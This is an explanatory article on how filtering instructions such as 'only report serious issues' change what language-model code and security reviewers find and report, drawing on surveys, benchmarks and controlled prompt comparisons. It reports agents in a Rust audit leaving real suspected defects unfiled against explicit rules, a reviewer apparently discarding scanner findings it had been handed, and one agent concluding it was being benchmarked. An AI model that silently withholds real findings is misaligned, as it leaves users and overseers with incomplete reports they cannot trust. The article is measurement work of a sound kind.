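# How instructions to report only serious issues affect what language-model reviewers find and report

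## How a language model reviews work, and how reports are scored

In a language-model review, someone gives a large language model a piece of work and asks it to list the problems. The work is most often a change to a computer program. Programmers have long read one another's proposed changes (called "pull requests" on GitHub, a code-hosting site) before adding them to a shared codebase, and models now do part of that reading. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of these developers, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves.

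Requests to the model often include a filtering instruction, such as "report only serious problems", "be conservative" or "skip the nitpicks", which tells the reviewer to leave some findings out. A finding is one problem that the reviewer states, with its location and an explanation. The instruction shortens the report, as intended. It is much less clear how many real problems are left out along with the trivial ones, and whether a model that returns a short report searched less, judged differently or did not report problems it had found. Most of the evidence dates from 2026 and comes from code and security review.

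People write filtering instructions because long reviews full of trivia go unread. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% of the developers who answered said that AI reviewers nitpicked at least half the time, and 53% said that the comments were wordy or overcomplicated at least that often. One interviewee expected colleagues to ignore the company's review bot because its early versions had been so noisy. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied about 54,700 comments by AI agents on GitHub and found that developers were less likely to act on the long and complex ones. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 closed pull requests that only AI agents had reviewed, and in 60% of them, at most 30% of the comments were signal rather than noise. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) write in *A Practical Approach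 to Verifying Code at Scale* that users will bypass a noisy reviewer. Yet the most common complaint in the Newman survey, at 54%, was that AI comments had not caught all the important issues.

Three wordings are typical. "Only report high-severity issues" sets a reporting threshold, the level a possible problem must reach to get into the report. This threshold is based on severity, meaning how much harm the problem does if it is real. "Be conservative" doesn't specify a scale, so a model could apply it to severity or to confidence, meaning how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the problem is real. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5* includes both instructions and warns that the model might follow them literally and report less. The documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review*, a product that reviews pull requests, uses both scales in an instruction for a folder of scripts: "only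 report if near-certain and severe."

Some review tools apply a reporting threshold by default. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the Codex reviewer flags only P0 and P1 issues in GitHub, which are the two highest priority levels. A team that wants Codex to flag typos in its documentation has to tell it to treat them as P1.

### The five steps of a review

Take a change that adds two small functions to the part of a website that handles logins:

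```js
function parseExpiry(text) {
  const n = Number(text);
  return Number.isNaN(n) ? 0 : n;
}

async function refresh(session) {
  const token = await requestNewToken(session.user);
  session.token = token;
  store.save(session);
}
```

`parseExpiry` turns a written expiry time into a number. `refresh` fetches a new login token and saves the session. Each has a fault modelled on a sample report in the *Code Review* documentation. A review of this change has five steps.

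1. Read the material. The model takes in the changed lines and, if it has the tools, the code around them.
2. Notice a candidate, which is a possible problem that the reviewer has not yet decided to report. Here there might be three. If the user logs out while `refresh` is waiting for the new token, the last line saves the session again and it stays active. `parseExpiry` returns 0 for text it cannot read, so a garbled expiry time looks like one long past, and nothing records the error. And `requestNewToken` might fail, with nothing inside `refresh` to catch the failure.
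3. Judge whether it is real. The model looks up the code that calls `refresh` and sees that the failure is handled there, so that candidate falls away. The other two hold up.
4. Judge how serious it is. A session that survives logout is a security hole. A misread expiry time costs somebody an extra login.
5. Decide whether to report it. Without a filtering instruction both faults go into the report. Under "only report serious issues" the `parseExpiry` fault stays out, and the reader gets no sign that the model ever saw it. That is a silent drop.

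The instruction is in the prompt from the start, so it could affect any step of the review, even though its wording applies only to step 5. The model might skim a dull helper function like `parseExpiry`, fail to pursue an odd return value, require more proof than usual before accepting a fault as real, or rate a moderate fault as minor. In each case, the reader receives the same report, with one finding.

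These steps divide a review into parts for analysis, but a model doesn't have to follow them in order. In a single-pass review, one model call both searches for issues and decides which to report, and the only record is what the model writes down.

### The harness

A language model reviews work through a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and program steps around it. The harness determines whether the model sees only a few changed lines or the whole codebase, whether it can run the code, and how many model calls one review uses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this harness an "agent harness" or "scaffold", and uses "evaluation harness" for the separate system that runs tests and grades the results. The article notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

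In *Code Review*, the harness separates the five steps. Several agents (copies of the model with tools) read the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. A verification step checks the candidate faults against what the code does. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts them.

A team can adjust all this with a file named `REVIEW.md`. According to Anthropic's documentation, the system pastes the file into the prompt of every agent in the pipeline as the highest-priority instruction. A filtering line such as "report at most five nits" (minor issues) therefore reaches the agents that search for issues as well as the step that posts them. The person who wrote it was probably thinking only of the posting.

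### Recall, precision and F1

To score a report, an evaluator needs an answer key, a list of the real problems in the work. A finding that matches a problem on the list is a true positive (TP). A finding that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A real problem that the report lacks is a miss, or false negative (FN). Two fractions follow:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

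Recall is the share of the real problems present that the report contains. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real problems. It is easy to do well on either one alone. A reviewer that flagged every line would have a recall of 100%, and a reviewer that reported only the single most glaring fault would nearly always have a precision of 100%. F1 combines the two through their harmonic mean, which stays near the lower figure:

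F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) shows how much the harness can change a model's scores. On 200 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCodeReview harness had a recall of 20.0% and a precision of 33.9%, for an F1 of about 25%. In Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding harness, the same model had a higher recall, 28.9%, but it made 4,580 comments. Its precision was 7.2% and its F1 was 11.6%. The comparison comes from the people who built the OpenCodeReview harness, so the size of the gap calls for some caution. Still, a score for Claude Opus 4.6 means very little unless the harness is named.

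### Two models review the same change

Suppose a code change contains 20 real defects, 5 serious and 15 minor. That is a lot, since Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports an average of 7.5 issues found on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of under 50. Two models review the change, and both prompts contain the line "only report serious issues."

The older model finds 12 of the defects. It largely ignores the instruction and reports 10 of them, along with 5 false alarms. The newer model finds 16, follows the instruction, and reports 6 of them, along with 1 false alarm.

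| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects noticed | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Serious defects reported | 4 | 5 |
| Minor defects reported | 6 | 1 |
| False alarms | 5 | 1 |
| Recall | 10/20 = 50% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Precision | 10/15 = 67% | 6/7 = 86% |
| F1 | 57% | 44% |
| Recall on serious defects | 4/5 = 80% | 5/5 = 100% |

The newer model found four more defects than the older one and reported every serious defect, as instructed. But a team that switches to it and keeps the old prompt will see recall drop by 20 points and F1 fall too, and may well conclude that the newer model is worse at finding bugs.

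The discrepancy arises because the two models missed defects for different reasons. Of the older model's 10 misses, 8 were defects it never found and 2 were defects it found but did not report. Of the newer model's 14 misses, it never found 4 and did not report 10. Recall counts both kinds of miss the same way. If recall included every defect a model found, reported or not, it would be 60% for the older model and 80% for the newer one, but an evaluator needs a record of the unreported candidates to compute that.

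When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it told users to re-tune their prompts and harnesses because the new model took instructions literally, while earlier models had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. This is the company's description of its own product, and it concerns instructions in general, not review instructions in particular.

Published scores can follow the same pattern. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave the same review prompt to Claude Haiku 4.5 and to the larger, more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6. On an outside benchmark of 50 real pull requests with 136 known issues, Haiku found 56 of the issues and raised 116 false alarms, for 41% recall and 33% precision. Sonnet found 30 issues and raised 55 false alarms, for 22% recall and 35% precision.

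On Kumar and colleagues' own benchmark of 150 samples, Haiku had a higher plain F1 than Sonnet, 0.365 to 0.343. Sonnet led by 0.543 to 0.485 on a severity-weighted F1, which counts a critical finding four times as much as a medium one and a low-severity finding half as much. Weighting can also reverse the ranking in the invented example. If a serious defect counts 4 and a minor one 0.5, the older model's recall is 69% and the newer model's is 75%.

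Kumar and colleagues suspect that Sonnet applies too conservative a threshold, and they describe its shorter output as a sign of "self-censoring". Their data can't show whether this is right, because they counted what each model reported and how much text it produced, and a model that found fewer bugs and reported all of them would produce the same counts.

### Where the answer key comes from

Nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real program, and how an evaluator handles this affects the scores, especially precision. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work as its answer key. Its scoring credits each planted error once and counts every other finding as a false positive, even if it correctly identifies a defect that was already there. Reporting such defects therefore lowers a reviewer's measured precision, and a filtering instruction that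 happened to suppress those findings would raise it without making the report any more accurate.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a reviewer finds the one known defect in each of 174 pull requests. Other correct reports count towards a separate usefulness rate, the share of comments worth acting on. The best systems found about a third of the known defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, but 78% of its comments were useful, so a team that looked only at those comments would have thought well of it.

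Matching a finding to the key also takes judgement, since two people can describe the same bug in different words. Kumar and colleagues accept a match automatically if the file is the same, the line numbers overlap to within five lines and the problem types are compatible. A language model decides most of the doubtful cases and can award half credit. Pereira and colleagues had three different models judge the same set of comments. The judges agreed on which reviewer did better but not on how well any of them did, so recall figures from different judges can't be compared reliably. Three expert developers who labelled 60 of the comments by hand also disagreed, with agreement between pairs ranging from 0.48 to 0.75.

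## Does the model search less or report less?

Kumar and colleagues suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was leaving out bugs it had found. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for some of its later models, most fully in *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*. The company writes that Opus 4.8 is better at finding bugs than earlier models, but that a team that tuned its review harness for an earlier model might at first see lower recall after upgrading. Anthropic calls this "likely a harness effect, not a capability regression."

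The suspected cause is a line in the prompt such as "only report high-severity issues," "be conservative" or "don't nitpick." Opus 4.8 might obey such a line more closely than its predecessors. It could search as thoroughly as they do and find the bugs, but leave out of its report those it judges to be below the prompt's threshold. Fewer investigations then end in a reported finding, especially when the bug is minor. Precision typically rises, and measured recall can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. Anthropic recommends asking the model to report everything it finds and filtering the results in a separate step.

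If the model found the missing bugs but left them out of its report, a follow-up question might recover them. But the instruction could also have affected an earlier stage of the review, by shortening the search or making the model judge possible bugs more strictly. If it shortened the search, a follow-up question wouldn't help, and the team would have to run the whole review again.

### From Opus 4.7 to the newest models

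The advice dates from April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. jc-aiwiki, a third-party wiki, summarizes Anthropic's general prompting guide as it stood on April 17. The summary already includes the warning that Opus 4.7, in a harness tuned for an older model, might obey "only report high-severity" and filter its own findings. It also mentions an 11-point gain in recall on a hard evaluation based on Anthropic pull requests. This number is second-hand, and it measures how well the model finds bugs, not what the filtering instruction does to the report. Anthropic's guides to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 contain no figure for either.

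Anthropic claims higher recall and precision for Opus 4.8 in internal evaluations and says it works well with prompts written for Opus 4.7. For Opus 5, Anthropic shortens the warning to a sentence and says that prompts for Opus 4.8 carry over well. These statements suggest that the change came between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A team that upgraded one version at a time would therefore have met the problem once, with Opus 4.7 in April, while a team that went straight from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 would have met it when it switched to Opus 5.

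It is unclear whether the advice still applies to the newest models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to separate guides for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and its short summaries of them don't mention code review. That is weak evidence that the problem has gone away, because the summaries for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 don't mention it either, even though both guides discuss it. The Fable 5.2 guide covers prompts and harnesses designed for earlier models. Anthropic tells readers to treat any technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to check it again before using it on another.

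### The argument in four steps

Anthropic's account amounts to this argument:

1. The newer model detects more bugs than the older one.
2. The newer model follows a filtering instruction more closely.
3. The team keeps its old prompt, including the filtering instruction.
4. So measured recall can fall although detection has improved.

The logic holds as long as the loss in reporting outweighs the gain in detection. Recall is a product of two shares:

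recall = share of real defects noticed × share of noticed defects reported

Suppose the older model finds 50% of the defects and reports them all, while the newer one finds 61%. The newer model's recall drops below 50% if it leaves out more than 18% of the defects it finds. Where most defects are minor, a model that followed the instruction "only report high-severity issues" would leave out far more than that.

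Of the premises, better detection has the most support. In *What Claude Opus 4.7 means for AI code review*, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reports that Opus 4.7 caught 68 of 100 known issues in the company's existing harness, while the setup then in production caught 55. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement between two OpenAI models in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*. With the same harness and reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 sol found 148 of 265 known vulnerabilities and the newer GPT-6 sol found 202. The evidence for Opus 5 is more mixed. Anthropic writes that the model's additional findings are mostly real issues, but CodeRabbit saw more noise, and weaker results on logic errors, race conditions (bugs that depend on timing) and misuse of programming interfaces.

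The evidence that the model follows instructions more closely is mainly Anthropic's own word. According to the Opus 4.8 guide, the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that nobody made, but Anthropic gives no measurement of this. Literal reading would also explain a drop in reported bugs better for some of the three typical phrases than for others. Taken literally, "only report high-severity issues" rules out every moderate bug. "Don't nitpick" rules out only trivia, so a strictly literal model should still report moderate bugs, and "be conservative" sets no literal threshold at all. If recall fell equally under all three, something other than literal reading would have to explain it.

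Anthropic adds that Opus 4.8 is most literal at lower settings of "effort", which controls how much the model thinks and works. At those settings the model also limits its work to what the prompt asks for, and Anthropic warns that it may reason shallowly on moderately complex tasks. A drop in recall at low effort could therefore occur as easily because the model searched less thoroughly as because it left out issues it found.

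A team can keep its old prompt when it switches models, but the model's behavior still changes. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) says that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6, reasons more, and hands less work to subagents (helper agents that it can start). A harness that relied on the model to open many files or to split a large change among subagents could therefore lose coverage even if the prompt contained no filtering instruction.

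Anthropic says only that recall may drop. Its guides don't compare one model's recall with and without the filtering instruction, and they offer no evidence that the model investigates as deeply as before, which is the claim that distinguishes Anthropic's explanation from the others. CodeRabbit's test shows that recall can rise when a team puts a new model into an old harness. That result would contradict Anthropic's explanation only if CodeRabbit's prompts contained a filtering instruction. Even then it might not, because the test looked for one known issue at a time, and the model would still report that issue if it was serious.

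### Asking for proof in an audit of Rust code

Some evidence suggests that a reporting threshold can shorten the search. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had agents audit git2, a package that lets programs written in Rust call a library written in C. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors but can't check the C code, so mistakes where the two languages meet are easy to miss. Momeu and Sen kept the harness fixed and varied one file of guidance. They tested six versions of the file with the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two with Claude Opus 5.5, running three audits per version.

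One version added only rules for handling suspected defects. The agent had to file one finding per underlying cause, attach the strongest evidence the defect allowed (usually a program that triggers it) and claim no more than the evidence supported. These rules set a threshold of proof rather than severity, so they are closer to "be conservative" than to "only report high-severity issues." The agents could copy from the project's public bug tracker, so Momeu and Sen compared the audits by new defects, meaning those not already public.

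| Guidance for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Findings filed in each audit | New defects in each audit | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34, 18, 35 | 18, 0, 14 | $0.93 |
| Evidence rules only | 14, 24, 27 | 2, 7, 9 | $0.52 |
| Three kinds of defect, no others | 22, 14, 17 | 7, 1, 5 | $0.47 |
| Target of 25 findings | 78, 62, 50 | 30, 30, 22 | $3.02 |
| All guidance together | 33, 53, 47 | 14, 20, 18 | $2.87 |

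With the evidence rules alone, DeepSeek filed fewer findings and tended to find fewer new defects. Momeu and Sen attribute this to agents stopping earlier when they are given only a demand for evidence. The cost fell by almost half, even though part of the money went into producing evidence, which supports their explanation. But the running times don't support it, since the three audits took 19, 16 and 30 minutes, against 21, 9 and 23 without guidance.

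The samples are small, and Momeu and Sen ran no statistical tests. One audit in each of these two groups stopped early, after restating issues from the tracker. Without those two audits, the comparison is 7 and 9 new defects against 18 and 14. The rules raised the share of findings with adequate evidence and a clear scope from 31% to 78%. There were few false alarms for them to remove, because the language model judging the findings rated only one of the study's 838 as false.

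Limiting the audit to three kinds of defect had a similar effect, and Momeu and Sen conclude that a narrow scope limits what the agent looks for as well as what it reports. The loss seems to come more from reduced effort than from reduced ability. Giving the agent a target of 25 findings raised discovery well above the unguided level, and when an agent received the target along with the evidence rules and the rest of the guidance, discovery did not drop as it had under the rules alone.

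Agents in the same audits also withheld findings. Each agent was asked to list every suspected defect it had considered and what became of it, and these lists include 716 suspected defects that the agents did not file. The scorers disagreed with 104 of those decisions, mostly because the defect was real and the agent had left it undecided for lack of a program to trigger it. Agents left such cases out even though the evidence rules prohibited dropping a suspicion merely because they hadn't yet found a trigger.

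Opus 5.5, a Claude model, comes closest to the behavior Anthropic describes. It left 124 suspected defects unfiled with no guidance, 13 of them real, and 91 with all the guidance, 28 of them real. It filed about as many findings in both cases (99 and 100) at a similar cost per audit ($9.46 and $10.20), while the number of new defects went from 15, 19 and 28 to 12, 18 and 16. So with the guidance it did about as much work but left out more of the real defects it had found. But the full guidance contained much more than the evidence rules, and it also changed some of the work. Opus 5.5 attached the output of a memory-checking tool to 48 findings instead of 3, which left less effort for searching.

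### Where reviewers lose the bugs they miss

An agent reviewing one code change starts from the changed lines, so it has less opportunity to skip the faulty file than an agent auditing a whole package, which must decide where to look. Yang and colleagues tested agents on real changes that had each introduced a security flaw into a large project such as Firefox or OpenSSL. They counted a report as a success only if it explained the cause of that flaw. Eight models failed 779 times in total, and Yang and colleagues used the tool logs and reports to sort the failures.

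| What the agent did | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| Never opened a file that held the flaw | 1.5% |
| Opened such a file but filed no finding at all | 21.6% |
| Filed findings only about other files | 9.4% |
| Filed a finding about the right file but described a different mechanism | 67.5% |

The changed lines pointed to the faulty file in nearly every task, so the 1.5% is not a sign of thorough searching. The largest group consists mostly of wrong diagnoses. In one example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program might already have freed. All eight agents reported something about the file, but four described a memory leak and the three GPT models described a logic bug. Yang and colleagues also found no clear sign that Opus 5.5 missed flaws because of low effort. On tasks of similar difficulty, it wrote about as much when it missed the flaw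 as when it found it.

Any of these groups except the first could include withheld findings. An agent that filed the wrong diagnosis might also have noticed the right one and left it out. Withheld findings should be easiest to spot where the agent filed nothing. Such cases made up 1.5% of misses for GLM 5.3 and 7.2% for Opus 5.5, but about 35% for GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna.

The prompts also differed. GLM and Opus ran in Claude Code and were asked to report each plausible failure and state their uncertainty. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI and were asked to report security issues in the changed files. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax M3 had the same prompt as GLM and Opus and still filed nothing in 29.1% of its misses.

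A better hint comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran GPT-5.6 sol both in the plain Codex CLI and in Codex Security, OpenAI's add-on for security review. Recall was 55.8% in the plain version and 47.5% with the add-on. The plain version found 31 flaws that Codex Security did not, and on 21 of them Codex Security filed nothing. Yet Codex Security wrote more than three times as much output per review and cost five times as much. This looks more like strict judgement or withheld findings than a shortened search, but the output also includes the work of checking candidate flaws. Codex Security also had its own rules, which confined it to the change and directly supporting code and ruled out long test runs, so Yang and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive.

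By contrast, Opus 5.5 reported more findings in Defending Code, a security harness from Anthropic. On the 260 tasks the harness completed, recall rose from 73.8% to 81.5%, and the average report grew from 2.5 findings to 8.4. The median cost also rose about tenfold, so more searching and a lower bar for reporting could both have contributed to the higher recall.

### A loss of recall that began in the search

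A reviewer can also catch fewer issues when its reporting instruction hasn't changed. *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how GitHub replaced its review agent's code-exploration tools with the shared set from Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant. GitHub expected an improvement, but in offline tests, reviews cost more and caught fewer issues.

The tool logs showed that the cause was the agent browsing the whole codebase. It searched broadly, guessed at file paths, read long stretches of code and carried all of it into its later reasoning. The new tools came with instructions meant for a general coding assistant, which often needs to understand a large area of code before editing. GitHub rewrote the instructions for review, directing the agent to start from the changed lines, form a specific question (such as who calls this function), narrow the search with lightweight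 lookups and only then read the exact lines it needed. In production, the average review then cost about 20% less than in the control group, and quality stayed about the same.

GitHub publishes no figures for the lost issues or their recovery, and it is describing its own product. Still, the case shows that a falling score alone doesn't reveal the cause. Someone who saw only the reports could have concluded that the reviewer had started withholding findings. In fact, the agent was reading too much of the wrong code, not searching too little. Counting tool calls would not have exposed the problem either, because GitHub found that the agent made a similar number after the fix but used more of them to read relevant evidence.

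### Records that would separate the explanations

The most direct test is to run the same model on the same work with and without the filtering instruction, and to keep more than the final report. The explanations predict different records:

| If the instruction makes the model... | Files opened and searches made | Candidates recorded | Verdicts on the same candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| search less | Fewer | Fewer | Unchanged |
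| judge differently | Unchanged | Unchanged | More rejected or rated minor |
| withhold findings | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, but fewer reported |

More than one of these can happen at once, as the Rust audits suggest. Tool logs show that a model opened a file but not whether it noticed anything there, and in the study by Yang and colleagues they didn't always include what subagents had read. Time and cost are only rough measures of how much a model searched, and in the Rust audits the two conflicted.

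A list of candidates is more informative, but asking for one changes the prompt. An agent that has to account for every suspicion might look at more of them or write down fewer. Momeu and Sen asked for the list in every version of their audit, which keeps the comparison fair, but their agents may still have behaved differently from a reviewer that isn't asked for one.

The model's reasoning could settle some cases. The best evidence for Anthropic's account would be a note there that a bug is real but falls below the requested severity. Such notes are hard to get from Claude models. Anthropic offers summaries of Opus 5's thinking, and the model might decline a prompt that asks it to write out its reasoning. In the Rust study, Opus 5.5's transcripts contained only empty reasoning blocks. DeepSeek's reasoning was readable, and it showed that in 15 of 18 audits the agent had concluded it was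 taking part in a benchmark.

Any such test also needs repeated runs. Of the 51 new defects in the Rust study, 15 turned up in only one of the 24 audits, and the three unguided DeepSeek audits had no new defect in common. With that much variation, one run with the instruction and one without could differ considerably by chance.

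## Experiments that change the reporting instruction

The closest published test of a filtering instruction comes from Snyk, a company that sells security scanners. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, their paper on Snyk's benchmark VulnBench 2.0. (SAST, static application security testing, scans source code for vulnerabilities without running it.) They had one model review the same programs under two prompts, only one of which restricted what it could report.

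### A security review with and without its exclusion list

VulnBench 2.0 consists of 20 open-source web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities, all reachable by an outside attacker. To match a vulnerability, a finding must name the right class. In most cases it must also locate, to within two lines, both where the attacker's input enters the program and the dangerous operation it reaches.

The benchmark's reviewers include `/security-review`, a command built into Claude Code. Its prompt excludes regular-expression denial of service (ReDoS), in which a crafted input keeps a pattern matcher busy until the server stalls, from its reports. It allows two other classes to be reported only at extremely high confidence: open redirects, where a site forwards visitors to an address an attacker chose, and prototype pollution, where an attacker alters a JavaScript object from which other objects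 inherit.

Tal and colleagues picked these three classes from the text of the prompt before they looked at any reviewer's results on them. The classes include 20 of the 108 vulnerabilities. In the main run, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 with `/security-review` matched 9 of the 20, while the company's own scanner, Snyk Code, matched 18. On 81 vulnerabilities in other classes, Opus 5 matched 71 and Snyk Code matched 67. The prompt may explain this pattern, or Opus 5 may be bad at finding those three kinds of flaw whatever the prompt.

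On October 1, Tal and colleagues therefore ran Opus 5 again at the same effort setting, but replaced `/security-review` with the benchmark's general audit prompt. The run finished on 19 of the 20 applications, and the unfinished one contains none of the 20 vulnerabilities in question.

| Vulnerabilities | Matched with `/security-review` | Matched with the audit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ReDoS (excluded) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
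| Open redirect (restricted) | 5 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Prototype pollution (restricted) | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| **All three classes** | **9 of 20** | **16 of 20** |
| Other classes | 69 of 78 | 71 of 78 |

The table leaves out seven cross-site scripting flaws in applications built with React and Angular, for which the built-in prompt has a separate rule. At least four of the flaws fall outside that rule, so they don't test it.

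The two runs disagreed on seven of the 20 vulnerabilities, and the audit prompt produced the match in all seven. If each run were equally likely to produce the match, a split this one-sided would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016, which is the p-value of McNemar's test. The gap is wider when location is ignored. Opus 5 reported a finding of the right class in the right application for all 20 vulnerabilities with the audit prompt and for 12 with `/security-review`.

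Tal and colleagues set three conditions for support of an effect of the prompt after seeing that the control was doing well overall, but before breaking the results down by class. The control had to match at least five more of the 20, the disagreements among the 20 had to favor it by at least 3 to 1, and recall on the other 78 could change by no more than 5 percentage points. All three conditions held, and recall on the other 78 changed by 2.6 points.

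Across all 105 vulnerabilities in the 19 applications, the audit prompt led to 93 matches and the built-in `/security-review` prompt to 83. Precision was nearly the same, at 73.2% and 74.8%, which implies about 127 and 111 findings in total. The built-in prompt therefore led to ten fewer findings that matched a real vulnerability and about six fewer that matched nothing. Some of those six may also have been real, since the answer key is incomplete.

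### How far the swap isolates the instruction

The swap replaced the whole user prompt, not just the exclusion list. The audit prompt tells the agent to cover all source files and trace every flaw from input to dangerous operation, which could help it find more vulnerabilities of every kind. But it found hardly any more outside the three classes. Of the 85 vulnerabilities there, including the React and Angular ones, five were found only with the audit prompt and two only with the other prompt. Of the 20 in the three classes, seven were found only with the audit prompt and none only with the other, so the two runs disagreed about four times as often on these.

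Both runs also had the same system prompt, which asks for "ALL security vulnerabilities" reachable through the source code. With `/security-review`, Opus 5 therefore had both a broad request and a narrow one, and its reports followed the narrow one.

Each reviewer ran only once on each application, and language models vary from run to run. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* by running six models three times with five prompts on four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 found the vulnerability in 11 of the 20 combinations of prompt and plugin in the first round, 14 in the second and 13 in the third. The count can therefore differ by three in 20 even when nothing changes between runs. Seven in one direction is harder to attribute to chance, though a second run of each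 arm would have been better evidence than any statistical test on a single pair.

The control also took place about a month after the main run. Tal and colleagues kept the tools, tasks and model name the same, but they can't rule out that Anthropic changed something in between.

All five authors work for Snyk, whose product competes with the reviewers in the test. The finding that a rival's default prompt hides real vulnerabilities helps Snyk. The control result is less favorable to the company, because Opus 5 with the audit prompt matched 93 vulnerabilities and Snyk Code matched 87. Tal and colleagues have published the run data and the scoring program.

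The experiment's largest limitation for this question is that the built-in prompt filters by category and confidence. The rules that Tal and colleagues describe include no line like "only report high-severity issues", so the experiment can't show what effect such a line would have.

### A reviewer that was handed the answers

The control alone doesn't show whether Opus 5 stopped looking for flaws in the restricted classes or found them and didn't report them. Another part of the benchmark provides better evidence, although Tal and colleagues don't use it for this purpose.

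In one configuration, Opus 5 ran `/security-review` at medium effort and also had to call Snyk Code once and consider its results. Snyk Code on its own had found all 11 open redirects, and it returned identical findings each time Tal and colleagues repeated the scan. The agent should therefore have received all 11, but its report matched only one of them.

A shorter search can't easily explain this, because the agent didn't have to search. It probably rejected the scanner's findings or held them back, which a rule demanding extremely high confidence would encourage. We can't be sure, because Tal and colleagues didn't record what the scanner returned to the agent.

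The run with the audit prompt cost 37% less than the run with `/security-review` and took about half the time, which also doesn't support the idea that the restrictive prompt shortened the work. But the built-in command may include other steps that add to the cost, such as checking its own findings.

### A lower bar that mostly added false alarms

Loosening a filter gave a different result in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, by Anand, Hou and colleagues (2026), which tested attack detection rather than code review. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked for signs of an attack in system audit logs, which record what programs on a computer opened, changed and sent. The models labelled each suspicious event low, medium or high. Anand and colleagues normally counted only "high" as an alarm, then tried counting "medium" too.

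Anand and colleagues made 40 comparisons, covering five models, four tasks and two log formats. Lowering the threshold for reporting reduced F1 in 30 of them and raised it in nine. They summarize the result as more false positives with often no change in true positives. Their detailed figures are slightly more favorable to the lower threshold, which uncovered additional attacks in half the comparisons. Results varied widely between models.

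| Model | More attacks found | F1 higher | F1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 of 8 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 of 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 | 8 |

GPT-5 gained most on raw logs. It caught 7 of the 13 attacks when only "high" ratings counted, and 12 when "medium" ratings counted too, while its false positive rate barely changed. GPT-5 had noticed the five additional attacks but rated them only "medium". The sample is small, and one of the four raw-log tasks had only one attack.

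Lowering the bar left little room for improvement in Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. With the strict bar, it had already labeled 134 of 166 harmless stretches of the condensed logs as attacks. It had also missed 13 of 24 cases of lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to another. It had not listed any of those 13, even as medium, so lowering the bar could not recover them.

Unlike in Snyk's comparison, the models here never received a new instruction. Anand and colleagues describe the comparison as another interpretation of the models' output, and neither the attacks found nor the false alarms decreased in any comparison, as would be expected from rescoring the same answers. The result therefore shows what fell just below a threshold, but does not show whether a stricter or looser prompt would have changed how the models searched or rated what they found.

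Anand and colleagues changed the prompt in a separate comparison. Their second version told the models to leave out common sources of false alarms, such as system-generated and temporary files in the search for stolen data. On that task, GPT-5 mini's F1 on the condensed logs rose from 0.12 to 0.62, and across the tasks, false alarms usually fell without a loss of true positives. So a filtering instruction can remove mostly false alarms if its author knows what causes them. But the second version also added examples, a request to weigh the evidence and the three-level rating, so the improvement can't be attributed to the exclusions alone.

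### A reviewer told to expect clean work

A much vaguer instruction seems to have had little effect in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. Abdo and Brom (2026) studied their own use of Claude Code on nine pieces of work, including a numerical solver, two technical books and the paper itself. At each stage, a separate reviewer agent checked a planning document or log against a fixed list of defects. The reviewer was told that "no defect found" was a legitimate answer and the one to expect most of the time.

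The reviewer gave that answer in 5 of 111 reports. The other 106 contained 508 findings, of which 75 were "blocking", 163 "serious" and 270 "observations". For 15 of the 20 documents, the first review had at least one blocking finding.

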